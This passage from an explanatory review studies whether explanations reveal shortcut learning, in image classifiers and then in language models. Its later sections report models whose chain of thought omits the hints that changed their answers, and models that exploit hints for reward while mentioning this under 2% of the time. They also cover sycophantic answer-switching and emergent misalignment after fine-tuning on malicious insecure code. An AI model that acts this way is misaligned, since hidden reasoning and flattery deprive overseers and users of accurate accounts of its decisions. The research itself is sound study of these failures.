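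Structural similarity may exaggerate the false alarms. An ideal tag heatmap is blank almost everywhere, and so is any faint heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues describe the bone-age heatmaps as quite faint, so some of the similarity probably comes from matching blank areas. That would inflate the known-signal scores too, so the gap between the known-signal and false-alarm scores is more informative. For bone age, that gap is only 0.09 to 0.21.

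Guided Backpropagation has the highest known-signal score, but its scores are high on every measure. The researchers cite earlier findings that methods of this type hardly respond to changes in a network's later layers. The method may therefore produce much the same picture whatever the model has learned.

Blur was harder to detect than the tag. On bone age, the known-signal scores for blur were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the heatmaps were little help even to someone who knew about the blur. An appendix table appears to give much higher values for the same comparison (0.49 to 0.92), which makes this result less certain than the result for the tag.

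### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how a chosen concept affects a model's prediction of a class. When they included the tag or the stripes among the concepts, TCAV exposed the shortcut and raised no false alarms. It did not expose the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for shortcut models and normal models did not differ significantly.

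Some methods try to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones, so nobody has to think of the tag first. When the researchers tried the segmentation step on their own images, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The last method ranks training images by influence, meaning how much the error on a test image would change if training gave each of them more weight. For a tagged test image, a shortcut model's top-ranked training images included more tagged ones than a normal model's. But to discover the shortcut, the engineer would have to pick a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. A standard quality check, which counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image, could mislead her. Because only one class has tags, relying on the tag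 improves the result.

### Does the evidence support the conclusion?

The shortcut models' heatmaps of clean X-rays looked quite different from the normal models'. Three of the four methods had cause-for-concern scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak similarity. They take the scores as evidence that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown tag, but by their definition a high score would support that conclusion.

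The engineer could not have used this difference, because she has no normal model to compare hers with. The difference also may not come from the shortcut, because two normal models trained from different random seeds produce different heatmaps too. The paper reports no score for such a pair. A score of about 0.37 would suggest ordinary variation, while 0.9 would suggest that the shortcut strongly changed the heatmaps of clean images. Without that baseline, the low scores are not evidence for or against the heatmaps.

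The measure also assumes that an engineer who does not suspect a signal never sees it. In the dataset of 1,000 X-rays described earlier, half the images have a tag. Anyone who inspects 20 random heatmaps of these images will almost certainly see some with tags, and may well wonder why the corner is highlighted. The known-signal score is therefore a better guide to what an unsuspecting person would see when a shortcut is common and visible. The cause-for-concern score suits shortcuts that are rare or absent from the available images.

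A heatmap can sometimes reveal a shortcut even on images that don't contain it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a model trained on pictures of cars with a small white marker in the top left corner and pictures of cats without one. It tests Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a network's internal feature maps. On images without the marker, the brightest point of the heatmap was still where the marker usually appeared 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a plain gradient map. A bright spot in an empty corner would look odd even to someone who didn't suspect a shortcut. But this is a single small example, and it probably worked because the marker was always in the same place.

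### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

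| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: normal model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told about the shortcut, all three types of explanation lowered the median rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, and the researchers mark each result as statistically significant. They still count this as a failure because participants did not clearly reject the model. That standard seems too strict. A drop from 4 to 3 takes someone from being ready to recommend the model to being undecided, and an undecided person might test it further.

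With SmoothGrad and TCAV, people who had not been told at least doubted the right model, since they gave the normal model a 4. The influential training images made people equally doubtful about both models, which would not help anyone choose between them.

A one-point difference is still weak evidence, because people who were told about spurious signals but saw no explanation rated the shortcut model one point above the normal one. That gap may be due to chance, or the shortcut model's predictions may have looked better. The medians also don't show whether the doubtful participants had found the shortcut or just felt uneasy.

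Only TCAV users who had been told about spurious signals gave the shortcut model a 2. A high TCAV score for "stripes" is easy to notice when someone has already listed stripes as a concept to test.

### Can a classifier find what people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain evidence of an unknown shortcut. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each kind, where guessing would score 0.5.

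The idea comes from information theory. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of explanations from shortcut models and normal models, the lowest average loss a classifier can reach, in bits, is

$$1-D_{\text{JS}}(P,Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy rather than $D_{\text{JS}}$ because their classifiers rarely came close enough to the lowest possible loss.

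They tested a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. The table shows the range of scores across these three signals.

| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (three-dimensional scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The hardest cases were clean images from classes that had never contained the signal, where the heatmap scores were 0.59 to 0.69 on dSprites but at least 0.98 on 3dshapes. These results partly supply the missing baseline, because the classifier was tested on models that were not in its training data. It must therefore have learned a systematic difference between shortcut models and normal ones, rather than just the variation between any two networks.

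Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the older measures can be very misleading. They invented an ideal explanation method and one that produced only noise. On the cause-for-concern measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. On the known-signal measure, the noise scored 0.965 out of 1. Their own scoring method gave the ideal heatmaps 0.82 and the noise 0.51. But Adebayo and colleagues found a structural similarity of almost zero between random images, so structural similarity probably depends heavily on the type of noise and the scale of the heatmaps.

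The reply does not solve the engineer's problem, though. The classifier learned from 70 models with the same shortcut it was meant to detect, and she has only one model. To build such a collection, she would already have to know the shortcut, and then she could just test for it. A practical detector would have to recognise kinds of shortcut that were missing from its training. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't perceive the information. On 3dshapes, their classifier was almost always right about heatmaps in which a person would see nothing wrong.

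### Unknown words of a known type

A developer may be able to guess what type of shortcut a model has learned without knowing the details. For instance, she may suspect that a few words determine the answer but not know which words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, offer a way to choose an explanation method for this situation:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a pair of words whose order determines the label.
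2. Insert made-up words of that type into copies of real examples, and set the labels to match. Do the same for a separate test set.
3. Train one model on the original data and another on the original data plus the altered copies.
4. Check that the model trained on the altered copies scores close to 100% on the altered test set, and that the other model does no better than guessing.
5. Use each explanation method to rank the words in every test example by importance.
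6. Count how often the made-up words come out on top.

Filippova and Ebert (2022) give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" in a summary also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. The label is 0 because "zeroa" comes before "onea". If only one of these words is present, the review keeps its original label. A model therefore has to use both words, and a good explanation should highlight both.

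If a shortcut has $k$ words, the precision of a method is the share of them that appear among its $k$ top-ranked words, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap\text{shortcut}(x)|}{k}$$

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. These are the results for ordered pairs in short film reviews.

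| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from masked text | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The best method for each model, BERT and the LSTM, was the worst for the other. Small technical choices mattered too. A gradient has many components for each word, and averaging them instead of taking their overall length cut BERT's precision from 1.00 to about 0.42. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large.

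A precision of 0.5 can mean that a method finds one word of every pair and misses the other, which could easily mislead a developer. For example, film-review models sometimes rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", and a developer who saw only "3" highlighted might not work out why.

For BERT, the size of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.87 in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. This qualifies Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion, because the explanation can find words that the developer never thought of. But the developer still has to guess the right type of shortcut and look at texts that contain it. Highlighting also suits only some types of shortcut, and would not clearly show that a model was counting the words two sentences share. No people took part in the test, so it didn't measure whether they would recognize the highlighted words as shortcuts. A made-up word like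 "zeroa" stands out, but a highlighted "not" might look like a good reason for the prediction.

Collecting highlights from many examples can make a pattern easier to notice. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that finds sounds that recur in the explanations for a class and has people review them. In recordings with deliberately correlated sounds, this revealed that a model used laughter to detect applause. Like Lapuschkin and colleagues' clustering of heatmaps, the method needs no prior guess about the shortcut, but the shortcut has to be present in the recordings.

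### Tracing an error to the training images

When the shortcut is missing from the test image, the training images may still show it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, find the training images that most influenced an answer and then make heatmaps of those images. They first measure influence by comparing gradients:

$$S(x_{\text{train}},x_{\text{test}})=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_{\text{train}}),\;\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_{\text{test}})\big)$$

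Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\ell$ for its loss on an image. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that reduces the error on one image also reduces it on the other. Next they calculate how $S$ would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, which gives a heatmap.

In their main example, Bacha and George added a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep but not of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without a square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, which would not help explain the error. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the new method highlighted the square. Grad-CAM had the opposite result in the textbook's marker experiment, so whether it reveals a shortcut that is absent from the image seems to depend on the model and data.

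Bacha and George's method fills a gap because it starts from an error and doesn't require a guess about the cause. But the evidence for it is limited. Anyone who scrolled through the sheep photographs would have noticed the red squares, so the method would be more useful for shortcuts that are rare or hard to see. In a larger experiment, the researchers varied the share of dog pictures that had a patch, and the heatmaps highlighted the patch more as that share grew. But the test images also had the patch, so the experiment did not measure how well the method finds a shortcut that is absent from the test image. The researchers also did not test whether people could use the heatmaps.

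### When do heatmaps help people?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested heatmaps on 1,150 people in three situations, including finding the bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad was the most useful method overall. None of the standard measures of faithfulness predicted whether a heatmap would help people. Thomas Fel, who worked on that study, concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that heatmaps are good enough for identifying biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. He suggests that one reason may be that they show which parts of an image affect a model's output but not which features of those parts matter, which is the difficulty with blur and scanner noise.

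Existing heatmap methods differ in many ways besides faithfulness, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied faithfulness directly. They asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Each curve wandered randomly, with a peak or valley added somewhere, and the AI answered A for a peak and B for a valley. A heatmap highlighted the peak or valley, but participants had to work out for themselves what mattered there. For some groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly covered the peak or valley. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

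| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would score 50%. Correctness clearly mattered, since people did worse with heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct than with perfect ones, though the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, 37 of the 51 participants could not name the rule, including 11 of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the model's answers correctly. A person can therefore learn to predict a model's answers without knowing what they are based on, as a doctor could with the tagged X-rays.

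People were also poor judges of their own understanding. The group with the least accurate heatmaps did barely better than guessing, yet 37% of its members agreed that they understood how the AI worked. A developer who feels satisfied after looking through some heatmaps has therefore learned little about whether the model uses a shortcut.

Baer and colleagues deliberately made the task abstract so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A radiologist who sees a highlighted hospital tag has much more knowledge to draw on. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether poor heatmaps were worse than none. The simulated AI always followed the intended rule, so the study leaves open whether people would notice a flawed rule if a heatmap displayed it correctly.

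## How do both problems appear in language models?

A large language model can rely on a shortcut just as an X-ray classifier can, and it fails in the same way when the shortcut feature stops matching the right answer. The language model can explain its answer in words instead of leaving people to read a heatmap, but the explanation is just more text from the model and may leave out the cue that determined the answer. The model may therefore be harder to interpret than it seems.

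### Where the shortcuts come from

Spurious correlations can enter at three stages of a language model's development and use. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for a task or a style of behaviour. Users then write prompts, which may include worked examples.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) lists several habits that models pick up in training. Models abandon correct answers when a user objects, which is a form of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. They also change their answers when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question, and use demographic stereotypes in decisions about people. Rules such as "agree with the user" reduce error on the training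 data but cause mistakes later.

Fine-tuning data can contain a correlation that nobody intended. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a dataset that Betley and colleagues built by asking GPT-4o for code with hidden security flaws, as if a malicious programmer had written it. A model fine-tuned on this code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal advice, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, the effect did not appear. The model had apparently learned the malicious persona along with the task. The persona is a shortcut only in a loose sense, because it was present in every example and so could not help the model choose between answers.

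A prompt can create a shortcut without any further training. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models four worked multiple-choice examples in which black squares marked the correct option. They then asked a new question with the squares beside a random option that the model had not originally chosen. A model that copied the pattern would switch to the marked option.

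Benchmarks can also reward shortcuts. Hypothesis-only models showed this for sentence pairs, and the same can happen with multimodal models, which take images and text. If a test asks what colour a banana is and the banana is nearly always yellow, a model can answer from the question alone. Testers could check for this by withholding the image or showing a green banana.

### Accuracy when the cue reverses

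Matton and colleagues measured how badly a shortcut can mislead language models. They tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on two tasks. In one, the model judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the prompt ended with a user saying that it was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they were unsure. In the other, the model decided from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and gender was the shortcut.

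The researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which one opinion, or one gender, accompanied 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. They then reversed this link in the test data. The average AUC was 0.062 for maths and 0.271 for occupations. The maths score means that the models ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only about 6% of the time, whereas models that were just bad at maths would have scored about 0.5. Fine-tuning on balanced data gave 0.688 for maths and 0.938 for occupations.

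Even before fine-tuning, the models had a strong tendency to follow the user's opinion, and they scored 0.113 on the same maths test. They scored 0.762 on the occupation test, so gender misled them much less. A near-total reversal is an extreme test, but users who ask a model to check their work can easily be wrong about it.

In a less artificial example, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They ran every summary twice, changing only the patient's stated gender.

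| Disease | Summaries | Answers that changed with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 531 | 53.5% |
| Heart failure | 243 | 37.9% |
| Diabetes | 572 | 35.1% |
| Asthma | 572 | 14.0% |
| Gout | 598 | 9.7% |

When the two answers differ, at least one must be wrong, because the medical evidence is the same. At least 26.75% of the hypertension answers were therefore wrong. However, the researchers changed the gender in the prompt but not in the summary. If a summary called the patient "he" while the prompt described a woman, the contradiction may have caused some of the changes in the answers.

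### Explanations that leave out the cue

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers may assume that this reasoning shows why the model gave its answer. To test that assumption, researchers plant a cue that they know affects the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features systematically changed the models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning.

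The usual version of the experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

If $L_h$ is the hinted option, $\hat y_h$ the answer given with the hint, and $c_h$ the reasoning, the result is

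$$\text{mention rate}=P\big(c_h\text{ mentions the hint}\;\big|\;\hat y_h=L_h\big)$$

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models with six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a longer explanation was not necessarily more complete. Chen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correct answers. When the models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

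Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint least often, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9%. Across the models, the rate was 53.9% when the hint was a user's suggestion. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

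These rates are much higher than the 2025 figures, but they depend on how the researchers count. Young cites his earlier comparison of three ways to classify the same 10,276 cases, which gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For users' suggestions, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance. Different tests can also give different results for the same model. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning.

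Reasoning models write a long draft before their final answer, and many products show only the answer or a summary. Young's keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that the models systematically suppress the information, which is a strong claim because a final answer is shorter and normally leaves out most of the draft. A keyword in the draft also doesn't prove that the model attributed its answer to the hint. Whatever the reason for the difference, someone who reads only the answer usually won't see the hint mentioned.

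Such failures also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a preference for "yes" would explain both answers better than the arguments do. The paper finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful, but not entirely.

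Comparable measurements of the newest commercial models are scarce. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, while Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety framework reports. The paper cites an outside evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues, which shows that models from different developers can be compared.

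### Does an omission make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of internal values, so any explanation a few sentences long must leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the explanations for switched answers did not mention the hint.

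They also tested those explanations in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60% in one. The written reasoning therefore affected some of the answers even though it omitted the hint, but this doesn't show that it explained them accurately. If a professor's suggestion led a model to write a one-sided argument for option B, deleting the argument might well change the answer, but someone who read the argument still wouldn't know why it was one-sided.

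Zaman and Srivastava also generated up to 128 explanations for each question. If $n$ of them switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one mention is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. For Google's Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 with 16 explanations. The other two models stayed below 0.5. When black squares or hidden metadata conveyed the hint, extra explanations made little difference.

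Gemma's high score does not mean that a typical explanation mentions the professor. If each explanation had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would include at least one mention about 90% of the time, even though 87% of individual explanations left it out. The score does show that the model can produce the missing information, which supports the claim that its explanations are incomplete. But a doctor who reads a single explanation of a diagnosis is still likely to miss the cue. An accurate explanation that omits the decisive cue does not reveal the shortcut.

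### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for the cue in a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

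Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. If $x$ is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes the features $h$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_Ex+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_Dh+b_D$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. The list may contain tens of thousands of features, but only a few are active for any piece of text. A person or another language model names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, mention features for Arabic text, citations in scientific papers and the Golden Gate Bridge.

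### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to remove a shortcut from a classifier. They tested their method, SHIFT ("spurious human-interpretable feature trimming"), on a classifier trained only on short professional biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this training data, so the labels fit a gender classifier as well as a profession classifier.

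1. **Train a classifier.** They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model.
2. **Find the features it uses.** They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy, and kept the 67 that mattered most.
3. **Judge the features.** They read the text that activated each feature and decided whether it was relevant to profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote language associated with women.
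4. **Switch them off.** They set those 55 features to zero.
5. **Retrain if necessary.** They trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies, with the 55 features still off.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column below shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender. A value of 50% means the answer did not depend on gender.

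| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Match with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any such data. Human judgement also worked well for choosing which features to switch off. When the researchers used gender labels to choose 55 features instead, overall accuracy was the same but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%. Using the same procedure on neurons raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%, and the neurons were nearly impossible to interpret.

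This is strong evidence that a person can remove a shortcut by reading features, at least in one small classifier. Marks and colleagues say that users need not know the shortcut in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully test that claim, because they built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for. Someone who didn't know about the shortcut might have kept a feature for "she" or spent less time on it. The method also doesn't let users interpret any part of the computation that the autoencoder fails to capture.

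### The spurious correlation removal score

SHIFT needs a person to read every feature, which makes it slow to repeat for hundreds of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turns it into an automatic score, in which a language model can replace the human judge. Karvonen and colleagues include a version without any judge in SAEBench, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. It uses gender labels to find the features most associated with gender, switches off a fixed number of them, and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns:

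$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy at predicting profession for the edited classifier, the original biased one, and one trained without the bias. The SHIFT figures before retraining would give a score of $(88.5-61.9)/(93.0-61.9)\approx 0.86$. A high score is meant to show that the autoencoder represents gender in a few features that don't also represent profession.

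In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, found serious problems with this score. He trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations made from known features, so he could check how well each one recovered them. He also included a perfect autoencoder built from the true features. The table shows the rank correlation between the removal score and how closely the autoencoders matched the true features.

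| Features switched off | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

With 500 features switched off, better autoencoders tended to score worse. Even with only 10 switched off, the perfect autoencoder ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a real language model, the score with 500 features switched off fell as the autoencoders trained, which would mean that training made them worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using this score.

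His audit undermines the score but does not show that SHIFT itself fails, because Marks and colleagues measured a particular classifier's accuracy directly and did not use the score to rank autoencoders.

The features themselves may also be unreliable. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. Two people who applied SHIFT to the same classifier might therefore have to judge quite different lists of features. Features can also miss cases they seem to cover. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with "S" that might miss 5% of such words because more specific features respond to them instead. A feature for "woman" could miss "actress" in the same way, so switching it off would leave part of the gender cue in place.

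*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) addresses some of this instability. An autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for rebuilding the activations from it. The new method forces the two to agree by making their inner product equal 1 for every feature. In standard autoencoders with about 4,000 features, roughly 20% never activated, and the method reduced that share to almost zero. Features also became more similar across random seeds. The removal score rose consistently for one language model and in most settings for another, but Chanin's findings make this the weakest evidence.

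Peng and colleagues argue that many disappointing results with sparse autoencoders come from using them for the wrong task. In 113 tasks that required detecting a known concept, a classifier trained on autoencoder features did no better than one trained directly on the model's activations. They think autoencoders are more useful for listing concepts that nobody had thought to look for, including spurious correlations in existing models. This distinction makes sense, because a developer who already suspects that a model relies on gender can test for it by editing the text, while a list of readable features might show her a cue she had never considered. But their main examples of success are finding concepts that predict clicks on news headlines and studying how models do arithmetic or write poems, so the claim that autoencoders can find shortcuts still rests mostly on argument.

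### Correcting answers from their path through the model

Sakib and colleagues try to correct predictions without identifying the shortcut at all. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to each earlier layer. For a yes-or-no question, this gives a margin at every layer $\ell$:

$$m_\ell=z_\ell[\text{yes}]-z_\ell[\text{no}]$$

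where $z_\ell$ is the score of each answer. Their method, trajectory-guided steering, compares the margin at an early layer, $m_e$, with the margin at the last one:

- If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a set amount, the method pushes the output further towards that answer.
- If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes towards "no".
- Otherwise, it leaves the output alone.

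The first rule can correct an error because a model sometimes generates a different answer from the one its layers favour. The push adds $2\alpha e$ to the final margin, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the push and $e$ is $m_e$ in the first case and $-m_e$ in the second.

On the hospital summaries, the method corrected 17.7% of the errors and made 1.3% of the correct answers wrong. Because correct answers far outnumbered errors, the net gain was 201 correct answers out of about 17,000. The share of answers that changed with gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose for two diseases. The method corrected 19.8% of the errors that depended on gender and 4.9% of the other errors, so it seems to act partly on the shortcut.

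However, most of the reliance on gender remained. The researchers describe the method as needing no additional data, but they used labelled examples to choose its settings. Tuning on a separate 30% of the data gave similar results, so choosing the settings this way probably did not inflate the gain much. The correction also does not show a doctor which cue had misled the model.

### Blocking a spurious correlation during fine-tuning

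In May 2026, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proposed a method called GRASP that works without labels for the spurious feature. It relies on the idea that a feature shared by every fine-tuning example, such as a malicious tone, will push the model's weights in the same direction each time, while a varied task will push them in many directions. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model normally and record the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$.
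2. Find the strongest single direction in each $\Delta W$, described by two unit vectors, $u$ and $v$.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again from the original.
4. At every training step, remove the part of the update $g$ that lies along this direction:

$$g\leftarrow g-(u^\top g\,v)\,uv^\top$$

The method blocks new reliance on the feature but does not erase what the original model had learned about it. A model could therefore still recognise a malicious programmer, which might help find security flaws.

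GRASP makes three assumptions. The spurious feature must push the weights in a consistent direction, the task must be varied, and the spurious push must be much stronger than the average push from the task. Under these conditions, the paper proves that the direction it finds is close to the true one, $u_S$ and $v_S$:

$$|u^\top u_S|\,|v^\top v_S|\ge 1-\frac{2\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}}-\text{sampling error}$$

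Here $\bar\alpha_S$ is the strength of the spurious push, $\|\mu_T\|$ is the strength of the task, and $r_T$ is the number of directions the task is spread over. If the spurious push is 10 times as strong as the task and the task covers 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96 before sampling error, where 1 is perfect.

The researchers tested GRASP on the insecure code, on subtly bad medical advice, and on financial advice from Reddit, where 70% of the posts leaned politically right. The task in the first two datasets was undesirable, so a model succeeded if it wrote insecure code or gave bad medical advice when asked, without becoming harmful elsewhere.

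| Data and measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: harmful answers to general questions, incoherent ones excluded | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: performance on the task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice: harmful answers to general questions, incoherent ones excluded | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Medical advice: adherence to the task (0–5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Reddit: probability of a right-leaning answer on other topics | 0.473 | 0.397 |
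| Reddit: substance of financial advice (0–5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

GRASP worked well on insecure code, where it did better than earlier methods that used labels. The Reddit results are more mixed. Before fine-tuning, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336 and the financial advice scored 1.69. GRASP removed more than half of the political drift, but the model still gave worse financial advice than it had before fine-tuning.

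Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets in which their assumptions plausibly held. A spurious feature with a weak or inconsistent influence could go undetected, and for a simple task the strongest direction might represent the task itself. The mathematics also can't show that a direction is irrelevant to the task, so the researchers advise inspecting the direction and using knowledge of the field to decide whether to remove it.

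### Averaging over edited inputs

Matton and colleagues proposed a method in October 2026 for users who can't retrain a model. They make several copies of an input that differ only in the shortcut feature, run the model on each, and average its predictions. For a biography, there would be one copy about a man and one about a woman. If $\tau(x,s)$ is the input $x$ edited to have the shortcut value $s$, and $M$ is the model's predicted probability, the new prediction is

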